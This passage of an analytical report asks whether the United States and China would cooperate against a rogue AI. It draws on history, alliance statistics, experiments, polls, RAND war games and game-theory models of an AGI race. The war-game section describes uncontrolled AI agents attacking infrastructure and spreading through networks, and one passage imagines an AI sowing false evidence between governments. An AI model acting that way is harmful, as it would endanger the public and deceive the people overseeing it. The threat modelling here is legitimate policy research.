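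Gorbachev visited Beijing in May 1989 to end the Sino-Soviet quarrel. On 4 June Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, and President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales and military exchanges. The Soviet threat to China had largely faded by then, so Bush had less reason to overlook the killings than he would have ten years earlier. ThePrint reports that the CIA and the Chinese military still quietly kept cooperating. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and nine months later Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 fighter aircraft. In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near the island, and the United States sent two aircraft carriers to the area.

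### Why the weaker threat produced closer cooperation

| Level | Nationalists and Communists, 1937–45 | United States and China, 1971–89 |
|---|---|---|
| Not exploiting the rival's distress | Mostly kept at first, broken repeatedly from 1939 | Mostly kept |
| Warning | Limited, through liaison offices | Detailed briefings on Soviet forces, which Beijing refused in 1975 |
| Acting in parallel | On separate battlefields for most of the war | Aid to the Afghan resistance |
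| Acting on a joint plan | Briefly, in Shanxi in 1937 | The stations in Xinjiang |
| Sharing secrets or control | A single command on paper only | Intelligence and some technology, but no shared command |

Japan occupied China's largest cities and killed millions of its people, while the Soviet Union never launched a major invasion. Yet the Nationalists and Communists cooperated less closely against Japan than China and the United States later did against the Soviet Union, so the graver threat was not enough to produce closer cooperation.

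Cooperation was harder for the Nationalists and Communists than for China and the United States, partly because the two parties shared a country. Almost anything one party gained from fighting Japan would help it in the civil war. China and the United States were separated by an ocean, and data on Soviet missiles gave China little advantage over the United States. They could also leave Taiwan as it was while they worked against Moscow, whereas someone had to govern each Chinese village as soon as the Japanese left.

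China's alignment with Washington may have depended as much on the inequality between the two countries as on geography. In 1979 China's economy was less than a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates, and Washington could share sensitive equipment without expecting China to catch up soon. The two are now close competitors, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so both conditions that made the alignment easy have weakened.

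### How the capitals remember it

In September 1981 Ye Jianying, the marshal whom Kissinger had briefed, proposed that the Communist and Nationalist parties cooperate again. Beijing saw the united front as a model for reconciliation. Taiwan's president, Chiang Kai-shek's son Chiang Ching-kuo, had already ruled out contact, negotiation or compromise with Beijing, and he kept to that position. He cited his party's experience of the earlier alliances, which the Nationalists blamed for their loss of China.

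The alignment against Moscow has also left different memories. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Establishment of Sino-U.S. Diplomatic Relations and Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping's visit* deals mainly with Taiwan and does not mention the stations or the intelligence. It attributes the wish to check Soviet expansion to the Americans alone, although Deng had urged them for years to do more. It also complains that Washington did not completely stop interfering in China's internal affairs. Peng calls the military cooperation a "forgotten memory" and notes that Chinese media censored a visit by Carter in 2014.

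American officials now describe the opening to China as a mistake, or at least as a policy that went on too long. In a July 2020 speech at Nixon's presidential library, Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, called for an end to "blind engagement" with Beijing and recalled Nixon's fear that he had created a "Frankenstein". An official who shares this view would hesitate to give China AI safety techniques that might also improve its most capable systems. A Chinese official who accepts the ministry's account might want a concession on Taiwan before agreeing to much else.

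## Statistics, experiments and surveys on rivals under a common threat

The alliance against Hitler may not be typical. Political scientists have compiled statistics on how allies behaved in wars since 1816, including little-known ones.

### How often states honour alliances

Early counts found that states seldom fought beside their allies. Alan Sabrosky, in "Interstate Alliances" (1980), found that they did so in 27% of cases when wars broke out between 1816 and 1965. Another study from the 1980s put the figure at 23%, according to Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

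These studies treated every alliance as a promise to fight, but many treaties require only consultation or neutrality, and others apply only to certain attackers. For example, the United States did not break the Southeast Asia treaty by staying out when India attacked Pakistan in 1971, because it had agreed to act only against communist aggression. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) checked states' actions against the terms of each treaty and found that states kept their promises 74.5% of the time up to the Second World War.

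Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, used the same method but added later wars, and the share of commitments honoured fell to 50%. It was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. States honoured only 37% of non-aggression pacts, the kind of treaty that Hitler signed with Stalin in 1939. Rivals are more likely to sign such a pact than a promise to fight for each other, so the 37% figure may be the most relevant to them.

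| Study | Period | What counted as honouring an alliance | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Fighting beside the ally | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816 to the Second World War | Doing what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Doing what the treaty required | 50% |

The newest estimate of alliance reliability is higher again, at about two-thirds over two hundred years (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*). Chiba, Johnson and Leeds also find that alliances became less reliable after 1945, especially those with many members, but they attribute the low figure for these larger alliances to a small number of closely related cases.

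Storm's figures for Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data imply that states honoured 36 of 59 defence commitments before 1945 and 6 of 43 from then on. Part of this drop comes from the definition of help. The data count a commitment as broken unless the ally sends at least 1,000 troops or loses 100 in battle. By this standard, the United States has not honoured any alliance since 1945. One of its supposed failures is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. The US Navy escorted Taiwanese supply ships towards the island of Jinmen, which China was shelling, and the United States gave Taiwan's pilots new missiles. China did not take the island. This yes-or-no measure cannot distinguish between the levels of cooperation, and would count an ally that sent only warnings and supplies as one that did nothing.

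The data also cover only wars between states, so they leave out the attacks of 11 September 2001, the only attacks for which NATO has invoked its promise of collective defence. They would also leave out a war against a rogue AI.

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states were more likely to violate their alliance commitments if their power or political system had changed since they signed, or if they were major powers or non-democracies. The United States and China are both major powers, and China's power has changed faster than almost any other state's. Nieman and Gibler dispute the finding about democracies, arguing that democracies look reliable mostly because they are in safe regions, where wars seldom test their alliances.

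### Alliances that never formed

The figures above count only signed alliances, so they don't measure how often rivals with a common enemy cooperate. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals each face a common enemy, 20 pairs sign an alliance, and 15 of those keep it. A researcher who studies alliances will report that 75% of them held, although only 15% of the pairs cooperated. Similarly, the Moscow talks of August 1939 don't lower estimates of reliability, because they ended without an agreement between Britain, France and the Soviet Union.

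Fear of the enemy's reaction can also stop an alliance from forming. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, ask why new alliances rarely provoke an attack from the state they are aimed at, even though that state would do better to strike before its opponents combine. In their model, the partners can hold off an attack by offering the enemy concessions, but this works only if the alliance is limited in strength or takes effect slowly. The alliances in the historical record may therefore be the ones weak or slow enough for their enemies to tolerate. Two governments preparing to shut down a rogue AI together would have a similar problem if the AI learned of the plan.

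Another bias makes alliances look worse than they are. An alliance that everyone believes in may deter attack, so no war ever tests it. According to Storm, wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19% of those active since, and weak alliances are probably over-represented among those tested. These biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The reliability figures are some evidence of how partners behave after making a formal commitment, but very little evidence of whether Washington and Beijing would make one.

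### How rivalries end

Research on rivalries avoids part of this problem because it starts with pairs of hostile states and follows what happens to them. In "Security, Bargaining, and the End of Interstate Rivalry" (1996), D. Scott Bennett estimated how different conditions change the chance that a rivalry will end in a given year. He found that rivals were more likely to settle when they faced a common external threat and when the issues between them mattered less to them.

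This somewhat supports Reagan's intuition, but the number of rivalries is small, and researchers have to decide after the fact what threatened both sides. Bennett's second condition may also matter as much as the first. Taiwan matters a great deal to Beijing, and the dispute over it remained unsettled despite a shared fear of Moscow and eighteen years of cooperation.

Karen Rasler, William Thompson and Sumit Ganguly give a common threat a smaller role in *How Rivalries End* (2013), which examines ten rivalries, including those between Egypt and Israel and between India and Pakistan. In their account, a shock such as a lost war or an economic crisis first leads at least one government to change what it expects from the rivalry. That government then makes a conciliatory move, the other side must reciprocate, and both must continue conciliating long enough for the new expectations to last. A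 common enemy could cause such a shock, but so could exhaustion. Egypt made peace with Israel after the 1973 war largely because its president, Anwar Sadat, thought Egypt could not afford to go on fighting.

Both studies look at whether rivalries end, which takes more than cooperating in an emergency. Rivals can fight on the same side for four years and remain rivals, as the Soviet Union and its Western allies did, and such cases count as failures in statistics on how rivalries end.

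### Boys at camp

In the summer of 1949, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought 24 boys of about twelve to a camp in Connecticut to create a rivalry and then try to end it. They divided the boys into two groups, which named themselves the Red Devils and the Bull Dogs. After a series of contests, the groups were fighting and calling each other names. The staff then arranged a softball game in which a team drawn from both groups played boys from a nearby town. Hostility eased for a while, but Sherif concluded that a common enemy was a poor remedy because it unites two groups against a third and so makes the next conflict larger.

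In 1954, at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma, Muzafer Sherif tried to reconcile two rival groups of boys, mainly by giving them problems that neither group could solve alone. The 22 boys, divided into the Eagles and the Rattlers, had to find a fault in the water supply, pool their money to hire a film and pull a stalled truck. Afterwards, about a third of the friends the Rattlers chose were Eagles, and about a quarter of the friends the Eagles chose were Rattlers, up from under a tenth in each group. The experiment did not entirely exclude a common enemy, since the staff blamed the water failure on vandals.

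Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018) describes an attempt in between, about which Sherif published little. At Middle Grove, New York, in 1953, he let the boys make friends before splitting them into two groups. The staff then tried to start a feud by secretly damaging the boys' belongings, expecting each group to blame the other. Instead the boys talked to each other and worked out that the adults were responsible. Sherif abandoned the experiment. Perry, who used his archive and interviewed former campers, argues that in Oklahoma he chose boys who did not know each other and that his staff encouraged the conflict he wanted.

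Perry's criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary boys become enemies as soon as they compete, as do other researchers' results. Lutfy Diab's version in Lebanon ended early because the boys' fighting became too violent, while Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer found little hostility between English scouts who already knew one another. But Perry's account also makes the failed Middle Grove study more relevant to rival powers. Someone was planting false evidence to divide the two groups, and the boys saw through it because they had been friends and could talk. The groups at Robbers Cave had no such history. If a rogue AI tried to make two governments suspect each other, they would need something like the Middle Grove boys' habit of checking with each other.

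### Students dividing a prize

The boys in Sherif's experiment gained something from working together and had nothing to fight over afterwards. Economists have tested the harder case, in which allies may have to compete for what they win. Ke and colleagues had students play the contest from their model, in which two allies face a single opponent. A wheel of fortune on the screen picked the winner. In some sessions the victorious allies split the prize evenly, and in others they competed with each other for it.

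The published results, summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), match the theory. Two allies who knew they would share the prize spent, between them, only half as much as their lone opponent, and they spent even less when they expected to fight each other. Former allies then fought harder over the prize than strangers did.

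The evidence is less firm than this suggests. In an earlier version of the paper, based on sessions with 240 students in Munich in 2010, Ke and colleagues reported that allies jointly spent about as much as their opponent, whether or not they would have to fight each other later. Former allies then fought each other about as hard as strangers did. The versions agree only that winning together did not clearly make players fight each other less hard.

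In the first six of the twelve rounds of the Munich sessions, players whose ally had spent heavily against the common opponent later spent more against that ally. They seem to have taken the ally's effort in the joint fight as a warning about the fight to come. American officials could have seen the Red Army, their ally against Hitler, in the same way in 1945. In the questionnaire afterwards, 48% of players who expected to fight their ally agreed that they had tried to spend less than the ally did, compared with about a third of those who would share the prize.

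*Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2015) reports a later experiment in which the winning allies could share the prize or fight over it. They fought more often when the peaceful split was unequal, and because they expected this, they did worse against the common enemy. Letting them make a non-binding promise beforehand not to attack each other made no difference, as Kydd's theory of costly signals would predict.

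An outside rival can increase cooperation even when beating it brings no material gain. In *Unity through rivalry*, Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen (2026) had 94 students in Nice play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Half of the students also competed against another pair, but winning brought them no money. Competition raised cooperation in the first round of each game from 39% to 55%. Over all rounds, the difference was five percentage points and not statistically significant, but in the last quarter of play it was about ten points and significant. Stringhi and colleagues conclude that competition made players more willing to start by cooperating and to punish a partner who defected. However, the other pair could not harm the players, and partners began as strangers rather than enemies.

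A real common threat would also make both rivals poorer. In a two-party conflict experiment by Villeval and her co-authors, players fought most often when their economic prospects were worsening and least often when their prospects were improving. The experiment did not study a common enemy, but its result suggests that an AI crisis that damaged both economies could increase both conflict between the two countries and their reasons to cooperate.

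### When a worse threat discourages cooperation

In *Common-Enemy Effects* (2021), the economist Kris De Jaegher distinguishes two main explanations in the literature for how a common enemy can bring people together. One is that danger makes each person's contribution more critical to everyone's survival, so even selfish people contribute. The other relies on group feeling.

Self-interest can also lead defenders to cooperate less as a threat grows. In the model from *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017), a harsher threat reliably increases cooperation only if the defenders can manage fairly well without each other. If they depend heavily on each other, a harsher threat encourages cooperation when helping requires a large sacrifice and discourages it when the sacrifice is small.

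An invented example with the same pattern shows how this can happen. Two powers each value survival at 100. Against a mild threat, their chance of survival is 40% if neither acts, 70% if one does and 100% if both do, so acting is worth 30 to each power whatever the other does. Against a severe threat, the chances are 0%, 10% and 60%, so acting is worth 10 if the other stays out and 50 if it joins in.

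If acting subtracts 20 from a power's payoff, both powers act against the mild threat whether or not they trust each other. Against the severe threat, fighting alone achieves almost nothing, so each acts only if it sees at least a 25% chance that the other will. The worse threat therefore creates an assurance problem that the mild one did not. If acting subtracts 40, neither power acts against the mild threat, but each will act against the severe one if it is at least 75% sure that the other will too. In this case, the worse threat makes cooperation possible.

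Danger unites people in fewer cases when the enemy adapts. If the threat responds to the defenders' behaviour, De Jaegher's model predicts more cooperation only if the defenders depend on each other very little. *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2014) compares an intelligent attacker with a natural threat. The attacker's intelligence matters if the defenders must commit first and the attacker can see who has not, because it will then attack those who are undefended. That can frighten everyone into defending, but with other values in the model it makes joint defence less likely.

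The effect of a common enemy depends partly on what it attacks. If it sabotages whoever contributes least, contributors may be locked into high effort, and *Threat of sabotage as a driver of collective action* (De Jaegher, 2022) shows that they can even end up better off than without an enemy. If it attacks links between partners, a link that only one side maintains becomes the obvious target, and *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect* (Hoyer and De Jaegher, 2023) finds that the whole network can fall apart. A communication line between Washington and Beijing that only one of them took seriously would be such a link. All of these are mathematical models with fully rational players, so they identify conditions to look for but do not show how often those conditions occur.

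### Robots as outsiders

Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray came closest to testing Reagan's idea, with robots in place of aliens. Their paper "Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?" (2020) reports six studies with 3,312 participants. People who worried more about robot workers tended to worry less about human groups other than their own. In the experiments, participants who first read or thought about the spread of robots in the workplace expressed less prejudice than a control group and were more willing to accept people of other races and religions as leaders or in-laws. In a simulated economy with robot workers, participants also divided pay more equally between people of different races. The researchers attribute the effect to what they call panhumanism, a sense that all humans belong to one group.

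Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found the opposite in the same year, in "Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration". In surveys from the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017, people who worried about automation were more hostile to immigrants. In an experiment about layoffs, participants who thought automation was the cause were also more inclined to discriminate against immigrant workers.

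The two findings are compatible if people sometimes see robots as outsiders, which makes other humans seem alike, and sometimes as a threat to jobs, which makes other humans competitors for the jobs that remain. Jackson and his colleagues accept that automation could make tensions worse in some settings. The reaction between the United States and China would probably depend on whether people saw a rogue AI as a stranger to both countries or as something that had given one of them an advantage. Neither study asked participants to rely on a foreign government or involved an AI that attacked anyone.

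The COVID-19 pandemic was a harsher test because it threatened both countries at once. Pew Research Center polls found that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 60% in 2019 to 73% in the summer of 2020. In the 2020 poll, 78% placed at least a fair amount of blame for the virus's spread on the Chinese government's early handling of it. Trade disputes and the crackdown in Hong Kong also damaged China's image in those years, so the virus did not cause the whole increase. But the common danger did not bring the two publics together when one of them held the other's government responsible for it. If the first rogue AI came from a Chinese or an American laboratory, the public in the other country might well react the same way.

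### What Americans and Chinese tell pollsters

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults about cooperating with China on AI, in a survey published as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). On average, respondents agreed that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race. They also agreed, on average, that it should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even at the risk of making the race worse. Some respondents first read a short passage about national strength, the danger of war or the common interests of humanity, but the passages changed the average answers only slightly.

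Later polls show the same combination. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, about four-fifths of Americans wanted AI safety rules even if these slowed development. A similar share thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. An American president could therefore cite public support for either an agreement with Beijing or a race against it.

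Wording can affect the answers considerably. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, had YouGov ask voters to choose between two approaches to AI. One was careful and controlled, and would prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use. The other was to move as fast as possible to become the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question presented caution as a way to stop America's enemies and did not mention working with Beijing, so a respondent could choose caution out of hostility to China.

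American opinion of China can change quickly without any new common enemy. In surveys by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, the share of Americans who preferred friendly cooperation with China to limiting its power rose from 40% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. The rise was mostly among Democrats, which suggests it had more to do with their view of President Trump's policies than with China. Voters whose views shift this much in a year would probably accept a joint effort against a dangerous AI if leaders they trusted supported it, though they might turn against it if something went wrong.

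In China, pollsters have mostly asked about AI and about the United States separately. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Despite this optimism, about nine in ten respondents to another poll supported an ethics and safety framework for every large AI model. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing conducted that poll of 566 people in April 2023, after an open letter in the West had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Only 27% supported the pause.

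Both samples have serious limits. Ipsos surveys Chinese respondents online, and they are more urban, educated and wealthy than the general population. The Beijing centre's respondents were also not a random sample. Foreign organisations need official permission to run surveys in China and must work through approved local firms, which makes it hard to ask directly about the government's dealings with Washington.

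Respondents may also conceal what they think. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick measured this in "Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?" (2024), using a method that hides each person's answer. People in one group see a list of harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. Another group gets the same list with one sensitive statement added, and the difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with it. More than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the estimate from the lists was 50% to 70%. Views on AI safety are less dangerous to express than opposition to the Party. But people may repeat the official line on the United States, and a poll would then measure the government's position more than public opinion.

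### From participants to governments

Officials may resemble ordinary participants more than critics of such studies assume. In "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared experiments on both political elites and the public, and found that the two groups usually responded to the same treatment in similar ways. If thinking about a common threat makes American adults warmer towards foreigners, it might therefore have the same effect on a White House adviser.

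That adviser, however, works in a group. Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed decades of experiments in "Beyond the Group Mind" (2003) and found that groups playing against groups compete more than individuals playing against individuals. Members of a group expect the other group to be greedy, and they encourage one another to act first. A lone student in Nice is therefore likely to be more cooperative than a national security council deciding whether to trust Beijing. The students also risked only a few euros, while a government that makes a mistake could lose its secrets or a war.

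The boys in Sherif's experiment could see each other and watch who was pulling on the rope to move the stalled truck. They did not have to wonder whether the truck belonged to the other group or whether helping would leave them open to attack.

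## War games and formal models of an AI crisis

In war games about AI, officials face an imagined crisis and decide what to do about China. RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has run many games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. One of them involves a rogue AI.

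### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of this game, which RAND held over two months from the spring of 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

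The game began with a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems, and similar attacks were being reported around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible, but the players had to recommend a response.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

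Seventeen of the fifty participants were current or former government officials. Eleven of those officials played in the fourth run, which had no analysts. In the third run, one official played alongside eleven analysts, nine of them junior. The fourth run is therefore probably the best guide to how a real committee would reason, but Smith and colleagues mostly report the four runs together.

### Whom the players blamed

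In every run, the players discussed who had probably launched the attack, because their preferred response depended on it. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought Washington would need to work with Beijing to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

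The players thought they could not combine these responses. Smith and colleagues point out that the United States would find it very hard to mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China to collaborate closely. A wrong guess in the first week could also do lasting damage, because China would see the mobilisation and might still be responding to it when the United States asked for help.

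An invented example shows how valuable it can be to know who is to blame. Suppose Washington must either mobilise against China or cooperate with it, and the right choice loses nothing. Mobilising loses 100 if an AI is to blame, because the AI spreads while the two countries confront each other. Cooperating loses 60 if China is to blame. If Washington thinks the two are equally likely, the expected loss is 50 from mobilising and 30 from cooperating, so it should cooperate. It should mobilise only if it thinks the chance that China is to blame is above 62.5%. An investigation that settled the question would be worth up to 30, so Washington should wait for the result unless the delay would do more damage than that.

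If the two losses were swapped, mobilising would be the better choice at even odds. The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them the same way, towards more aggressive responses. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Washington could take these steps at home without deciding whether China was an enemy or a partner.

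### After the players learned it was an AI

In all four runs, once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, they said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. In one run, players added that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so governments would need another secure way to talk.

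The players still distrusted China and asked for ways to deter Beijing and other governments from taking advantage while the United States dealt with the attack. In terms of the five levels of cooperation, they wanted a joint plan with a country they did not trust to leave them alone. Their ideas for fighting the AI ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Some of these ideas could also have alarmed Beijing. For example, the use of such a weapon against a data centre in China would be hard to distinguish from an American attack on the country.

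Smith and colleagues report a general wish to coordinate with foreign partners, but they do not name an ally or say what the players would have asked of one.

The change between the turns is good evidence that attribution would shape what American officials want, but much weaker evidence that the two countries would cooperate, because nobody played China. A Chinese team might have ignored the back channel, or demanded that Washington first prove the agents were not American. The organisers also told players that the AI was responsible, whereas real intelligence agencies would more likely give a probability, and Beijing would have its own estimate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise with more uncertainty, in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign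 interference.

### When players disagree about the main threat

Robot Insurgency belongs to a series that, according to Girven, one of the organisers, includes 52 runs of nine scenarios. Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of another scenario in the series, one that began before anything had gone wrong. Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

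The players in Two Moonshots disagreed about China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Both groups were weighing the danger from the rival against the danger from a third party, the comparison at the centre of Walt's theory, and they reached different answers from the same briefing. In Robot Insurgency, the organisers settled that question by announcing that the AI was loose, which probably explains much of the agreement among its players.

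RAND's later exercises provide less evidence about working with Beijing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI caused a pandemic while governments and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance, and the report's key takeaways do not mention China. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how senior German, Dutch and French officials responded to a simulated crisis in which criminals exploited a fictional AI model. This added non-American players, but because criminals caused the crisis, the officials did not face the question of whether to ally with a rival against an AI.

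In the game Intelligence Rising, teams usually play technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), its developers found that governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. A government whose data centres suddenly failed would therefore have some reason to suspect its rival.

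In *Red Kraken*, CSIS describes its exercise of 21 July 2026, which cast China purely as an attacker. A bipartisan group from two US House committees played the United States in a 2027 crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent played China, using Chinese military doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, freight railways and logistics software. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, it turned to the commercial software that the military used to move supplies.

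CSIS begins its account with the news that AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, but its game included no AI acting on its own and gave the American players no opportunity to cooperate with China. The exercise is still relevant to attribution, because CSIS concluded that Beijing could delay an American mobilisation while keeping its intentions ambiguous. A rogue AI might well attack the same systems as China would, and an official who had practised for a Chinese attack would readily blame China if ports began to fail.

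### Exercises with Chinese participants

Chinese and American specialists have role-played an AI accident together in unofficial talks, known as Track 2 dialogue. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes one scenario, relying on an unnamed former senior American official who took part. In it, a weapon controlled by an algorithm and owned by one invented country hit a plane and killed another invented country's pilot. The country that owned the weapon had to show that it had not intended this. The participants soon realised that when relations are as tense as those between the United States and China, neither government would believe such a claim.

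In this exercise everyone knew whose weapon it was but could not tell whether its owner had meant to fire it, whereas in Robot Insurgency nobody knew who had launched the attack. If a government told its rival that an AI built on its soil had escaped, the rival might similarly suspect that the escape was a cover story. The former official said that the exercise was an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss general principles. That is an American's view of their reaction, but both sides went on to draft standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents, which suggests that they took the problem seriously. The official still expected neither country to let the other lead an investigation on its territory.

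A Harvard exercise in 2018 showed how easily a serious AI incident can remain secret. The Davis Center's *Race Against AI* describes how an AI incident brought the American team close to starting a nuclear war, until a game specialist deactivated the country's nuclear weapons with about five seconds to spare. The Americans could hardly have warned anyone in those last seconds, but the teams playing China, Russia and NATO did not learn of the incident until the final debriefing. The US government had similarly treated its false missile alarm of November 1979 as an internal matter.

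The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), written by the organisers of a simulated Taiwan conflict, raises the possibility that Americans playing China may simply give it American reasoning, which it calls mirror imaging. This could distort a rogue AI game in either direction. Americans playing Beijing might accept Washington's evidence too quickly, or might copy the hostility they expect from China.

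### A model of the race

Formal models treat both governments as rational and assign them payoffs, so no one has to play China. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace of development or a faster one with less attention to safety. Exactly one country builds AGI first and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*.

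If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the shared harm from AI that escapes control, people who use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, or a great-power war.

The table shows the payoffs when *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, first for a small shared harm and then for a larger one.

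| Choices | Payoff | If *c* is 10 | If *c* is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | (*A* + *B*)/2 | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates: its own payoff | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 70 | 50 |
| One accelerates: the other's payoff | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* | 50 each | 30 each |

If *c* is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 30 if the rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 if both had held back.

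If *c* is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 50, so neither wants to abandon mutual restraint. But if its rival accelerates, a country gets 10 by holding back and 30 by accelerating too. The countries now face an assurance problem, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. In general, this happens when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the expected gain from accelerating while the other country holds back, which is 20 here.

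With the same payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is at least 20/*c*. That threshold is two-thirds when *c* is 30 and one-fifth when *c* is 100. A greater shared danger therefore makes cooperation easier, but some trust is always necessary, because if its rival accelerates, a country suffers the full harm whatever it does.

That last result depends on how Abraham and colleagues define the danger. In their model, both countries suffer *c* if either accelerates, even if the careful country builds AGI first. If the harm instead occurred only when a country that accelerated got there first, holding back would reduce the danger as well as a country's own chance of winning. With *c* above 80, a country would do better to hold back even if it knew its rival was racing, so it would not need to trust its rival.

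The two countries in the model also agree on how large the danger is, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If one thinks *c* is 30 and the other thinks it is 10, the second will accelerate, and the first will too if it realises this, even though it fears the result more. Two Moonshots suggests such disagreement is likely, since even players on the same American committee differed over the danger.

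### Repeated choices and sabotage

Abraham and colleagues also let the race run for many rounds. In each round there is a probability *s* that neither country builds AGI. Both then collect ordinary profits from their AI, *C* for each country if both hold back and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If the countries keep the same strategy throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *s*)/*s*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

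With *c* at 10, the expression in square brackets equals 10. If *s* is 0.9, restraint is stable as long as careful development earns at least about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If *s* is 0.5, the difference must be more than 10. Countries therefore find it easier to hold back while AGI seems far away. Each country can also threaten to race permanently if the other cheats, but the threat works only if both can detect cheating and expect enough further rounds for the punishment to matter. If *s* falls as the technology improves, an agreement could weaken just as AGI comes close, unless fear of *c* also grows.

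RAND's second model adds the possibility that the two countries attack each other's programmes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and the option of striking first. Each addition makes competition worse. Conditions for cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI appear only when the model includes catastrophic risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or an AI that pursues the wrong goals.

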